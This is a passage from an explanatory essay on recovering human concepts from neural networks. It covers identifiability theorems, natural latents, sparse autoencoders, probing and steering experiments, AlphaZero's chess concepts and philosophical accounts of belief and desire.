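The theorem also requires any set of concept values to have different probabilities in at least two classes, unless background concepts alone define the set. Under these conditions, each class-dependent concept can be recovered separately, up to order and an invertible transformation of its scale. Sleeve length might therefore come out as its logarithm, or with long and short reversed, and nothing labels it "sleeve length". The background concepts can be recovered only as a block.

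Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that structural diversity can be absent. If all dog breeds share features such as "barks" and "furry", comparing breeds cannot isolate those features. In tests on artificial data, the recovered variables correlated more closely with the true ones when structural diversity was present. On photographs of clothes, changing one recovered variable altered a pullover's sleeve length, and changing others altered its torso length and shoulder width. The photographs came with no true values for these variables, so the researchers judged the match by eye, which is weaker evidence. People had also supplied the classes, so the method started from distinctions that already mattered to them.

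### Language models as mixtures of log-probabilities

Text rarely comes with such labels. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, instead assume that hidden concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment generate the text. Each concept takes one of a fixed list of values, and concepts may depend on one another. Once all of them are known, however, the text so far, x, and the next token, y, must be independent:

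p(x, y) = Σ p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z),

where the sum runs over all combinations z of concept values. The language model has the softmax form used in the proof of linear identifiability, and the theorem assumes that it has learned the true probabilities. Its last hidden layer then satisfies

f(x) ≈ A × [log p(z₁ | x), log p(z₂ | x), …] + b,

where the list contains the log-probability of every value of every concept, and A and b are a matrix and a vector that don't depend on the text. If a passage makes past tense 90% likely and present tense 10% likely, for example, the entries for tense are −0.11 and −2.30. Each coordinate of the hidden layer is roughly a weighted sum of these two numbers and the entries for all the other concepts.

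The result requires the diversity condition from linear identifiability. It also requires the text to almost determine the concepts. Formally, the conditional entropy H(z | x), the average uncertainty about the concepts after reading the text, must approach zero.

The remaining condition compares what different next tokens imply about the concepts. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For any two tokens, the distance between the resulting distributions over concepts must shrink faster than

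1 / |log(1 − e^(−H))|

as H approaches zero. This bound itself approaches zero, so every pair of tokens must come to imply almost the same distribution over concepts.

Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable because a token usually relates to few concepts, while each concept relates to many tokens. But tense seems to be a counterexample. If past tense is 95% likely given "walked" and 5% likely given "walks", the distance for tense alone is 0.9, and the distance for all the concepts together can't be smaller. The theorem may still describe real models approximately, but this condition makes it hard to explain why. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the error is when the text leaves some uncertainty.

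Even if the formula holds exactly, a researcher must still find the individual log-probabilities without knowing A. Many combinations of a matrix and a list of concepts produce the same vectors, especially when there are more concepts than coordinates. Liu and colleagues therefore assume sparsity in the probabilities, since a log-probability near zero means that a concept value is almost certainly present. They warn that, with limited data, several sparse solutions may fit equally well and some may be meaningless.

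### Natural latents and guaranteed translation

Two people can communicate without knowing the true variables behind the world, provided that each can work out what the other's concepts refer to. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure of this in advance. Their agents, Alice and Bob, are Bayesian, meaning that they represent their beliefs as probabilities. They agree on how to divide some part of the world into two observables, X₁ and X₂, and they assign the same probability to every combination of values. But each explains the observables with a latent variable of their own, and these can be quite different. (Wentworth and Lorell present this as a form of Quine's indeterminacy.)

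They require each agent's latent variable to satisfy mediation, which means that it fully accounts for the relation between the observables. Once the latent variable Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ must be independent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent variable is redundant if either observable is enough to determine it. There are then functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

with probability 1. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

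Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob uses. The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob's latent variable is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, with two possible values, "hot" and "cold". Let p be the probability that Alice's variable is "hot" given the value of Bob's. Alice can read her variable off either X₁ or X₂, and the two readings must always agree. But the observables are independent given Bob's value, so the readings are too, and they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero only if p is 0 or 1, so Bob's value determines whether Alice's variable is "hot" or "cold". The same reasoning works for variables with more values, because a variable that is independent of itself must be constant.

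If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. The conditions are therefore sufficient. They are also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. X₁ is always a mediator, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Bob's variable is therefore guaranteed to determine Alice's only if X₁ does. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's variable too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, and Alice's variable already had to satisfy mediation.

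The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's variable might contain much that Alice's lacks, and she might be unable to reconstruct his. But if both variables are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information under different labels.

### A gas and a coin

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The observables are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so temperature is almost redundant. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about those in the other, so temperature is almost a mediator too. Bob might instead track the average energy of the molecules or keep a complete record of one chunk. Either would determine Alice's temperature, although she could not reconstruct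 the complete record from the temperature.

Few latent variables meet the conditions exactly, as the word "almost" suggests, so the theorem allows for errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure the failure of redundancy by the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observable, and the failure of mediation by a KL divergence. If these are at most ε_red and ε_med bits, the uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains once the mediator is known is at most

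ε_med + 2ε_red.

They use the example of a coin of unknown bias. Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator because the two batches are independent given the bias. The majority is nearly redundant. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, both batches will almost certainly have a majority of heads, but if it lands heads 51% of the time, the majorities differ in nearly two cases out of five.

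Averaged over all possible biases, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. This is roughly because the majority is in serious doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty in that range is close to one bit. Since ε_med is 0, by the theorem the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers this limit to 0.058 bits, because Carol can work out the first batch's majority exactly from that batch.

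The majority is not a natural latent. If one batch has 900 heads, the other will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that most flips were heads doesn't account for this. The bias is closer to being one, since 1,000 flips give a good estimate of it. Grouping the flips is essential because a single flip gives very little information about the bias.

### Three claims about natural abstractions

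In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, all the information that matters far away can be captured in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

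Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is mainly about convergence, and supports only part of it. If natural latents exist and two agents meet the assumptions, each agent's latent variable must contain the information in any natural latent. The theorem does not show that either agent will represent that information separately, or use it. For example, someone who explains the gas with a complete record of one chunk has all the information about temperature but may have no concept of it.

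Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect such a concept. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that can pass on only limited information would tend to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system with unreliable inputs would tend to track it. These reasons are plausible, but they are not part of the proof.

Abstractability is closer to an assumption of the theorem than a consequence, since whether the physical world contains many useful natural latents is an empirical question. Human-compatibility is also an empirical question, since the theorem would apply equally to a natural latent that no human language has a word for.

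Erik and colleagues similarly pointed out that no earlier theorem in this research programme implied that different minds would learn the same abstractions, that the abstractions would form a discrete set, or that they would have few dimensions. They also objected that several claims had only proof sketches and that others held only in infinite limits. The 2025 theorem has a full proof and explicitly allows for error in finite systems, but it leaves the three larger gaps open.

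The lack of discreteness matters most for recovering a single concept. In the earlier example, two chunks of the rotating gear share both a speed and a temperature. Speed alone is not a mediator, because the chunks also share a temperature, so the natural latent is speed and temperature together. Any invertible re-encoding of the pair is equally natural, including one that mixes them. Alice and Bob can therefore translate the pair as a whole, but they face the same problem of choosing axes as before. To separate speed from temperature, they would need other observables that share only one of them.

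### Disputes over variables, codes and goals

Whether a variable is a natural latent can depend on which observables are chosen. In an example from Erik and colleagues, two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Suppose both are close to +10 or both are close to −10, with small, independent, bell-shaped deviations. The sign is then very nearly a natural latent, since either position reveals it and the positions are otherwise independent. Another standard description of the same system uses the particles' midpoint and separation. These two quantities are independent, and only the midpoint reveals the sign, so the information about the sign is no longer redundant. Wentworth and Lorell handle this by assuming that the agents agree on how to divide up the world, but two minds with different senses might not.

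Erik and colleagues also object that having information is different from having it in a usable form. Suppose Bob stores the temperature in an encrypted form that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. His variable still determines the temperature, so the theorem applies, but no one could carry out the translation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a translation exists, but they don't limit how hard it is to find or compute. They also note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. For a researcher trying to read concepts off a network, how hard a translation is to compute may matter as much as whether it exists.

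*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a more sweeping criticism, attributing shared concepts almost entirely to similarities between the minds that have them. Systems with different senses, environments, computing limits or goals will form different concepts. The essay illustrates this with a game in which a player moves a cursor around a board of 36 squares and flips them between black and white. A short program for making the top half black and the bottom half white will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while a short program for making a black centre with a white border will use "centre" and "border". A program with unlimited memory could instead list what to do at every square.

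A defender replies in the comments that systems should not need similar goals and constraints to converge. If highly capable, general-purpose systems in the same environment failed to converge because their goals differed, that would count against the hypothesis. Narrow systems may learn only some of the natural abstractions. Different senses delay convergence but need not prevent it, since people developed concepts of radio waves and infrared light without being able to see them. On this view, there are other ways to model the world, but natural abstractions take far fewer resources to use.

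The reply accounts for the game, which is a very narrow task. The natural latents theorem wouldn't predict convergence there anyway. If the starting colours are independent, knowing one part of the board doesn't help predict another, so there is no shared information for a concept to summarise. But the reply makes the hypothesis harder to test. Unless its defenders specify beforehand how general a system must be, they can explain any failure to converge by saying that the system wasn't capable enough.

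### Concepts without a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell state that a natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if each observable determines some common quantity and the observables are independent once that quantity is known. Two shoppers, for example, might each call half of all tomatoes ripe and agree 75% of the time. All four combinations of verdicts occur, so any common quantity that each verdict determines on its own must be a constant, such as "somebody gave a verdict". A constant can't explain why the shoppers agree more often than chance, so their verdicts have no natural latent.

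Allowing errors doesn't help much. One shopper's verdict is an exact mediator, but knowing the other's still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a maximum of 1. The constant is exactly redundant, but its mediation error is 0.19 bits, which is all the information the two verdicts share.

Fairness may be more like the shoppers' verdicts than like temperature. Some villages might divide a harvest equally and others according to how much work each person did. A single division often won't show which rule a village follows, because the two rules give the same result when everyone has done the same amount of work, but a hundred divisions probably would. The village's rule might then be a good approximate natural latent over two large groups of its decisions, and outsiders who learned to predict those decisions could translate the rule into their own terms.

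However, they would have translated the rule that the village follows. The theorem requires agreement about predictions, and people who predict every decision correctly can still disagree about whether the rule is fair. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could look for something that judgements of fairness share across many villages. If a common core exists, it might be a natural latent over the villages' decisions, but it could leave out most of what people in any one village mean by "fair".

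## Experiments that look for human concepts inside networks

The theorems on recovering concepts rest on assumptions that researchers can rarely check in a large trained network. Experimenters can instead look inside the network for something that behaves like a particular human concept. They can do this in three ways, and success means something different for each. They can train a probe for a concept chosen in advance, break the network's vectors into many small features and name these afterwards, or change a vector and see whether the output changes as expected for that concept.

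### Training a probe

A researcher probes a hidden layer for ripeness by fitting a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant, as in the example of the two tomato sorters. The sorter's own weights stay fixed.

A successful probe shows that a simple model can decode ripeness from that layer. This result is not very informative by itself, because the camera's raw pixels also contain enough information to work out ripeness. Researchers therefore fit the same kind of probe to the raw pixels and to a copy of the sorter with random weights. If the probe on the trained layer predicts ripeness much better than the other two, training has made ripeness easier to decode. The later layers might still not use this information, just as a hidden layer might encode the colour of the crate even if the crate has no effect on the output.

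### Finding features and naming them afterwards

Probes can find only concepts for which somebody has labels. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. The standard version (called ReLU) turns a hidden vector h into a longer list a, and then rebuilds h from that list:

a = max(0, W h + b)

ĥ = D a + c

Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the constants b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so most entries of a are zero for any one input. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. The Top-K version drops the second term and sets all but the k largest entries to zero.

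To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. Researchers can score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on new inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a high score doesn't show that the feature has any causal role in the network, and that even random structure can get high scores.

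The penalty on activity can also favour features that combine several concepts. Suppose that redness and roundness have directions at right angles, that every direction has length 1, and that ripe tomatoes usually have 3 units of redness and 4 of roundness. Two separate features need a total activity of 7 to reproduce this, while a single "red and round" feature pointing between the two directions needs only 5. If the combination is common enough, the autoencoder may learn a separate feature for it.

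Finding the features that respond to a concept is also different from working out which concept a feature represents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both concepts and features as sets of examples. In its illustration, every picture of a tiger activates features 1, 2 and 4, but pictures of cars also activate feature 4. A search for features that respond to tigers will therefore find feature 4, even though the accurate label for that feature is "tiger or car".

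Requiring several features to be active together can narrow the set of vectors that qualify, but Zhang and colleagues prove that in a ReLU autoencoder this set is always convex. Suppose underripe and overripe tomatoes lie on either side of the ripe ones. A convex set that includes all the tomatoes unfit to eat must also include the ripe ones between them, however many features are combined.

### Changing a direction

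The third method, called steering, tests whether a supposed concept direction affects the network's output. The researcher runs an input through the network up to some layer, shifts the vector there along that direction, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the direction represents ripeness, moving the vector forward along it should raise the network's estimate of ripeness without changing its estimate of weight.

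A successful result shows that the push changes the output in this way on the inputs tested. It doesn't show that the network normally relies on that direction, especially if the push is large enough to produce a vector unlike any that arises in ordinary use.

### Four concepts tested together

Most studies look for one concept at a time, so they can't detect whether changing one disturbs the others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and subject area (news, science, fantasy or other). They looked for these concepts in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, whose weights they kept fixed.

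They also varied the correlation between two labels in the training sentences, for example by making positive sentences more often about science. Probes identified the concepts better than sparse autoencoders until the correlation reached 0.9, although their quality began to fall above 0.5. If two concepts always occurred together, as redness and ripeness did in the training greenhouse, no method could separate them without further assumptions.

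The sparse autoencoders seemed to do well when judged by correlations alone. Most features responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover all four concepts from them almost perfectly. The main fault was that each concept was spread over many features, so a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

Steering gave a less favourable result. For each value of each concept, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest activity on the training sentences. They then used probes at the last layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. A feature's selectivity is the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in the values of the other three concepts. The table gives the results for training sentences with a low correlation (0.1) between labels:

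| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, average | Pythia-70M, best | Gemma-2-2B, average | Gemma-2-2B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means the side effects add up to about three and a half times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect is less than half the size of the intended one. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between pairs of sentences and, under certain assumptions, provably recover the concepts that vary. They were among the best at identifying concepts, but their features weren't reliably more selective.

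Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once, and the combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 or more. The features therefore hardly interacted, yet each still changed several concepts. Showing that two features occupy separate parts of a network's space does not show that each controls a single concept.

These results may exaggerate the problem. The experiment steered features to five times their highest observed activity, which is far outside the normal range, and the probes measured a hidden layer rather than the text a model would write. Mueller and colleagues also mention a finding by Arad and colleagues that features that detect a concept in the input mostly don't control it in the output, so the best detector may have been the wrong feature to steer. The experiment used simple sentences and only four concepts. Even so,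 it shows that good correlational scores can't replace a test of what a feature does.

### Features that change with the random seed

If sparse autoencoders found the network's own units, two of them trained on the same network should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the autoencoders' starting weights.

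The features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first used an algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. They did this once with the directions that detect the features (the rows of W) and once with the directions that rebuild the vector (the columns of D). A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is not very strict, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

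Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M and found that they shared only 42% of their features. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger language model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

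The unshared features had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder was active on short groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two features was 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss features that a person would find meaningful.

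Agreement increased with longer training and decreased with larger autoencoders. It was also higher for ReLU autoencoders than for Top-K ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred. Another study had matched features across the layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned that the autoencoders it used had all started from the same seed, which probably explains part of that study's success.

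Other work raises doubts even about the features that recur. Paulo and Belrose describe research in which a second autoencoder, trained on the directions found by the first, split them into more specific parts. A larger autoencoder may also replace one feature with several narrower ones. A narrow feature can also displace a general one. For example, if there is a feature for the word "lion", the feature for words beginning with L may stay inactive when "lion" appears. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a network's space rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

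More recent studies narrow the problem but don't solve it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can function well without reproducible features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that single features depend on the seed, but the subspaces they span recur. Two autoencoders can therefore find the same plane but represent it with different axes, which is the difficulty the identifiability theorems describe.

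### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Some researchers look for a whole procedure rather than a single concept. Suppose a sorter should accept a tomato only if it is ripe and large. It might work out "ripe" and "large" separately and then combine them. To test this, a researcher runs an unripe large tomato through the sorter and replaces the part of the hidden vector that supposedly holds "ripe" with the same part from a ripe tomato. If the sorter follows this procedure, it should now accept the tomato. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. When it is high, researchers say the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network.

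The part that holds "ripe" may be spread across several coordinates, so researchers transform the vector with an invertible map, swap coordinates there, and transform the result back. They normally allow only linear maps such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, so passing the test doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every output is reachable from each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

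In the tomato example, the swap combines "ripe" from one tomato with everything else from another, and the result may not match any vector the sorter has ever produced. An unrestricted map can send this mixture to any hidden vector that makes the later layers output "accept". The swap then gives the predicted output because the map was built to produce it, whatever procedure the sorter follows.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They trained a small network to compare two pairs of inputs and report whether both pairs matched or both differed. With linear maps, the accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair separately dropped sharply in the third layer, as if the intermediate results were gone. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights.

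The result was more extreme with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm first identifies who is giving, then names the other person. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from some examples will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the maps failed. Testing on new kinds of input may therefore expose a map that has memorised the answers. Linear maps also gave more sensible results, since their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that networks store concepts linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference.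 Other researchers have strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, so using only linear maps could miss those concepts.

### The same picture from two different networks

Correct output doesn't guarantee orderly internal structure either. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw one picture. The network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Each hidden unit has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display everything the unit does as a picture.

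One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, while an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' weights and structure. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that drew it into ordinary layers, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The retrained network's picture looks identical to the one from Picbreeder.

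In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could alter the height of the mouth, and changing another could make the skull wink. Changing single weights in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

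Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure fractured, because information about one thing is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should vary separately affect each other. They considered whether a rotation might reveal hidden order, as it does in the tomato sorters. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and random changes to all the weights at once still showed disorder in the trained network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two representations can match in every observed output and still differ under intervention.

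Whether large networks have the same fault is much less certain. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, an old language model, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. This is weak evidence, and newer models make fewer such errors. The comparison of skulls is also uneven, because Picbreeder users chose among mutated images and so probably favoured networks whose mutations still produced recognisable images, while gradient descent involved no such selection. The experiment does show that two networks can give the same output for every possible input while only one has a separate part for the mouth.

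### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Finding human concepts in language models is not very surprising, because they learn from human writing. AlphaZero, a chess program developed by DeepMind, is a better test because it learned by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the outcome, and its search procedure uses these estimates to compare possible continuations.

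McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network for human chess concepts. Most of the labels came from functions that compute the concepts directly. Some of these functions were parts of the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, such as its scores for threats and for material (the value of the pieces on the board). They wrote 116 others, including one for whether a player has both bishops. They trained linear probes on every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

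For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw board, on the network with random weights, and on the network early in training. From about 32,000 of a million training steps onward, accuracy rose quickly across the first ten or so layers and stayed level in the later ones. The controls make it unlikely that the probes were computing the concepts themselves. Training must have made the concepts easier to read from the network, although nobody had given AlphaZero any of them.

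This is some of the better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because people and the machine learned the concepts largely independently. But people invented the game, and the probes were fitted to positions from human play. Chess players also keep the concepts that help them win, so any strong player of the same game may need similar ones.

As AlphaZero got stronger, its representation of threats became more like Stockfish's and then less like it. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers late in training. The probe for Stockfish's total score sometimes rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 of the extreme cases, Black's queen could be captured. A plausible explanation is that AlphaZero's network had already taken the capture into account, while Stockfish's function scored the board as it stood.

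McGrath and colleagues say that concept-based methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. Their probes can read something close to "threat" or "material" from AlphaZero's layers, but this doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves.

### Chess concepts new to grandmasters

A probe can't find a concept that has no human label. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and chess players lacked. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and excludes irrelevant information, and they assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in a hidden layer.

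Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own search in place of labels. For a given position, they recorded the hidden vectors z along the sequence of moves the search rated highest and along worse ones. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as little total weight as possible, that made v·z higher along the better sequence at each step. When the better plan was to avoid something, they required v·z to be lower instead. They left out pairs of sequences that the search rated about equally, since the choice between those might be arbitrary.

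Many of these directions could be meaningless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. First, they trained another AI agent on positions that exemplified a direction and kept the direction only if this training sped up the agent's improvement on such positions. Random directions gave no improvement. The second filter kept only directions that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. The researchers searched two late layers, where the vectors from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than those from grandmasters' games.

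In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row, to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board. This reduces the immediate pressure and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them, but they roughly describe this one as piece manoeuvres that span the board.

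Four of the world's leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, were taught concepts from AlphaZero through example positions instead of verbal explanations. They looked for the best moves before and after studying AlphaZero's choices. Afterwards, their moves matched AlphaZero's more often, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

The result suggests that a network can contain usable knowledge that its human users lack, and that people can learn at least some of it. But the study was small, and comparing each player's results before and after teaching can't fully separate the effect of learning a new concept from that of practice with AlphaZero's general style. Schut and colleagues also found that the new concepts often combined familiar ones in ways that went against traditional principles, so the grandmasters may have mainly lacked a sense of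 when to apply concepts they already knew.

Schut and colleagues tested whether a concept from AlphaZero helps another player choose moves, whereas a probe tests whether someone can read a concept off a vector. Their test is closer to the philosophical view that a concept is an ability. But the grandmasters studied positions, not the vector itself, so their success doesn't prove that AlphaZero's choices depended on that vector.

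### What "the concept is in there" can mean

Joshi and colleagues argue that many claims about networks fail to generalise because researchers support one kind of claim with evidence for another. They borrow three levels of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and apply them to a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
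|---|---|---|
| Does the hidden vector predict refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer produces the refusal |
| Does changing the vector change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether this is the model's usual mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new attacks |
| Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work for other prompts |

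The last question may be easier in one way to answer for a network than for a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one vector changed. But it is hard to know whether the change altered only one concept.

A common reply is that interpretability methods need only be useful. If steering makes a model refuse harmful requests, it may not matter whether the direction is "the" concept of refusal. This is reasonable as long as the model's inputs are familiar. Joshi and colleagues answer that an identifiability guarantee would also specify when the method should keep working. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, even an autoencoder with such a guarantee can't separate them.

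They also stress that what researchers find depends on which tests they can run. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a test with a magnet distinguishes them. Likewise, a probe might fail to distinguish two features that have different effects when steered.

At its weakest, the claim that a network contains a concept can mean that a simple probe identifies the concept much better from one of the network's layers than from the raw input or an untrained network. AlphaZero meets this standard for many human chess concepts. A stronger claim is that changing the layer changes behaviour in the way expected for that concept, without affecting unrelated behaviour. Few of the features in the four-concept experiment met this standard. The claim that a concept is one of the network's own basic units would also require the same unit to appear regardless of the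 random seed.

Each of these claims holds only for a certain range of inputs. Zhang and colleagues say a group of features separates a concept if it is active for all of the concept's examples in the data and for nothing else there. To approximate the concept, the group must also match it on points outside the data. In the training greenhouse, a redness feature would separate the ripe tomatoes without approximating ripeness.

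## Arguments that knowing a concept differs from pursuing it

Suppose an experimenter found a network feature that matched ripeness exactly for every tomato inside and outside the greenhouse. The experimenter still would not know which tomatoes a robot built on that network would pick. Philosophers have long debated a similar gap in people between believing something and wanting it. AI researchers disagree about how far training closes the gap in machines.

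### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. Thompson's encyclopedia entry *Intention* (1998) explains that when a list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, while a desire moves its owner to make the world fit it.

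Turning the metaphor into a definition is harder. One attempt distinguishes belief from desire by how each responds to contrary evidence. When a person sees that the basket has no tomatoes, the belief that it contains tomatoes tends to disappear, while the desire for tomatoes tends to persist and send the person back to the stall. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject accounts of this type. One difficulty is that people sometimes keep a belief despite the evidence, and sometimes lose a desire once it looks hopeless.

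Another attempt defines desire by action alone, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) recounts a counterexample by Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and the thought makes her so nervous that she serves that way. She does what she believes will cause a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Some philosophers therefore define a desire as a state whose function is to produce action. The player's belief doesn't count as a desire under this definition, because making her miss is not its function.

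### Whether a belief can move anyone to act

David Hume wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. On the view named after him, believing that there are tomatoes in the kitchen won't move someone to go there unless they also want a tomato, or something a tomato would help them get. *A treatise of humean nature*, by Neil Sinhababu, defends a strong version of this view. It claims that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state, and that reasoning can produce a new desire only if it starts from an existing one. It follows that no belief motivates action by itself.

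The Humean view risks becoming trivial. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action has a desire behind it by definition. To make a substantial claim, a Humean needs another way to tell desires from beliefs, which is why direction of fit matters so much to the view.

Motivational internalists hold that judging an act to be right or good necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If such judgements are beliefs, then some beliefs motivate. For example, someone who judges that it would be good to attend a school parents' meeting seems, for that reason alone, to have some inclination to go. Critics cite cases such as depression, in which a person may still believe the meeting is worth attending but have no inclination to go. A Humean can also explain the usual case by supposing that most people have a standing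 desire to do what is good.

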